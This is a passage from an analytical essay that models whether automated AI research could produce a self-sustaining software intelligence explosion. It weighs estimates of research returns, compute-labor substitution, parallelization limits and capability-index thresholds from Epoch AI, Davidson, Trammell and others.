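The first row uses the rate from the NanoGPT speedrun, where model size is fixed. The last two rows use Anson Ho's best guess for all training and the top of his 80% range. A forecaster who puts compute's elasticity at 0.67 would expect self-sustaining acceleration only near the top of that range, while one who puts it at 0.33 would expect that acceleration at Ho's best guess.

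Forecasts that leave out compute can show much faster acceleration. Ho and Whitfill estimated λ and β for three fields of AI research, measuring research input by the number of people publishing papers. Chan and colleagues average these estimates and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months and no other bottleneck appears, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

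This calculation credits labor with everything that compute contributed. If experiment compute in these fields outgrew the number of authors by as much as it outgrew staff at OpenAI, an εK of 0.67 would lower the return to labor from 1.39 to 0.34, and progress would slow after automation. Chan and colleagues warn that compute growth probably biased the estimates of r upward. A λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress.

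### How substitution changes the condition

Unless the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly 1, labor's elasticity changes as AI labor accumulates. Whitfill and Wu worked out when efficiency would eventually grow explosively with compute fixed. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 | Labor's elasticity approaches 1, so the scarcity of compute stops mattering |
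| σ = 1 | (1−εK)·r > 1 | Labor's elasticity stays at 1−εK |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 | Fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort |

The last condition requires ideas to become easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because even a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion. Their estimates of σ, 2.58 and −0.10, fall on opposite sides of 1, so they don't show which condition applies.

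These conditions describe the long run, and progress can behave differently at first. Suppose efficiency has been growing tenfold a year and εK is 0.67. The return to labor is then 0.66, too low for acceleration. But if σ is 2.58, labor's elasticity rises from 0.33 to 0.5 once the lab has about 3.2 times as much labor, after which progress accelerates. If efficiency has instead been growing 50-fold a year and σ is 0.71, the return to labor starts at 1.12, and progress accelerates only until labor has grown by 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt and think it would still be notable.

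### The argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) argues that limited compute would soon stop a software-only acceleration. Earlier work at Epoch AI had found such an acceleration about as likely as not if researchers' effort was the only input. The essay argues that this assumption is most likely wrong, because research also needs compute for experiments. According to the essay, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress among the kinds of software studied, each around three- to fourfold a year, but this correlation isn't enough to determine how strongly compute and labor complement each other.

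Epoch AI borrows an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7. It argues that if AI research were similar, the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. The essay doesn't show the calculation, but the CES function supports the conclusion. If compute and labor start with equal output elasticities, ten times the labor lowers labor's elasticity from 0.5 to 0.27. Progress would then still be accelerating only if r were above 3.7.

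The essay's other evidence is that software libraries and coding tools had already automated much of research programming without dramatically speeding up research. This is consistent with research tasks complementing one another, but, as the essay acknowledges, it provides little evidence about labor and experiments. The observation is also out of date, given METR's estimate that AI sped up Anthropic's research in the year to October 2026.

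Davidson's essay for Forethought replied to this argument. Davidson doubted that estimates based on small changes in the ratio of labor to capital apply to AI, and pointed out that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. One explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that a sudden influx of workers soon runs short of equipment, but people eventually invent ways of producing things that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. This can take decades in a factory, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks.

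AI research can be reorganized in more ways than a washing machine factory can. With abundant labor, researchers could run smaller and better-chosen experiments, whereas a factory has no clear equivalent of a small-scale test. Davidson also thinks AI research has several routes to progress, including better data and better software around existing models, so a shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked all of them. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but they don't supply a replacement. Expecting a reorganization within days may be optimistic, because finding out which new ways of working succeed would itself take experiments.

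Davidson tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude in less than a year without new hardware. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) predicts that an explosion would probably last for at least several orders of magnitude, compared with less than one in the Epoch AI essay.

### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

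Davidson also challenged the assumption that one input stays fixed. If better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, as readers of Whitfill and Wu's study also argued, the number of experiments and the amount of AI labor both rise in proportion to A. Research effort then does too, whatever the value of σ, so even strong complementarity between the inputs no longer imposes a ceiling, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.

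But the same process must also have reduced the compute that experiments needed in the past, so we have to re-estimate r. Effective experiment compute grew at 1.3 + 1.1, or 2.4 a year. With εK at 0.67, that lowers r from 0.96 to 0.58. The new r exceeds 1 only if εK is below 0.16, the same threshold as in the Cobb-Douglas case. So Davidson's argument makes an explosion possible when compute and labor are complements, but with efficiency tripling each year, an explosion still requires compute to have contributed very little.

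The argument fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, because better algorithms don't change how many of those a lab can run. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion would not be possible in that case. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, though many smaller improvements in Barnett's catalogue did not.

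Davidson answered that researchers may learn to extrapolate from experiments that use a shrinking fraction of the lab's compute. Davidson also pointed out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is strong evidence against compute and labor being near-perfect complements. It is weaker evidence against their being moderate complements, because labs hired many more researchers during those years, which could have made up for the drop in experiments.

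### Limits on working in parallel

All of these conditions assume that more research effort always speeds up progress, with a constant λ. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't hold for very large increases in effort. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test each change, often over several rounds.

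AI research has two limits of this kind. Many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any of them. Researchers also have to divide up the work, share results and avoid duplicating them. AIs doing research may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in the number who can usefully work together, but not an unlimited one.

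In Trammell's model, effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the inputs or the technology for using them in parallel. Suppose a lab's inputs grow a hundredfold but it can coordinate only ten times as much work as before. With λ at 0.6, progress becomes 4 times as fast instead of 16.

The long-term outcome depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps up with research inputs, the usual conditions for an explosion apply. If it improves more slowly than those inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more gradually. If it improves only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

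So even a labor share of 100% wouldn't guarantee an explosion. If efficiency grew more slowly than research inputs in the past, an explosion can't happen in Trammell's model or in the standard one. If efficiency grew faster, the historical rates no longer determine whether one would happen. More chips wouldn't shorten a long sequence of dependent steps, though such limits, like the diminishing returns in the apple-picking model, are easy to mistake for a shortage of compute.

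Trammell also lists ways automation could help without adding researchers, such as AI systems becoming smarter or more varied in how they think.

### How close are labs to the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI's contribution to research is already large enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

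r × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points gained per unit of ln A) > 1

They set r at 1 and the last number at 6.5, which makes each doubling of efficiency worth about 4.5 points. Acceleration then requires each point to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

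For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16-point difference between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI now makes staff four times as productive, as Anthropic's researchers reported in a survey, productivity rose by (ln 4)/16, or about 9%, per point. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an upper limit and conclude that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining over this period.

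Two of the three numbers hardly depend on the split between compute and labor. The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models' scores with their training compute, so it doesn't depend on research inputs, though it assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. The value of r is the same for any split because Cunningham and colleagues assume equal growth in compute and staff. With Ho and Whitfill's unequal growth rates, the threshold would vary only between 12% and 18% as εK goes from 0 to 1.

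The gain in research effort per point depends directly on the split between compute and labor. A fourfold gain in researchers' productivity raises research effort fourfold only if labor is the sole input. With a Cobb-Douglas function, the gain is 9% times labor's elasticity, or about 6% if εK is 0.33 and 3% if it is 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the true gain is smaller for this reason but don't adjust the figure.

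The adjustment doesn't change their conclusion, since 9% is already below the 15% threshold. It would matter if algorithms had been improving faster. With efficiency rising tenfold a year, as in Ho's best guess, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. A gain of 9% per point would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but 3% would not.

An average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the latest eight points, the average gain over those points would be about 17% per point with labor as the only input, above even the original threshold, and about 6% with εK at 0.67.
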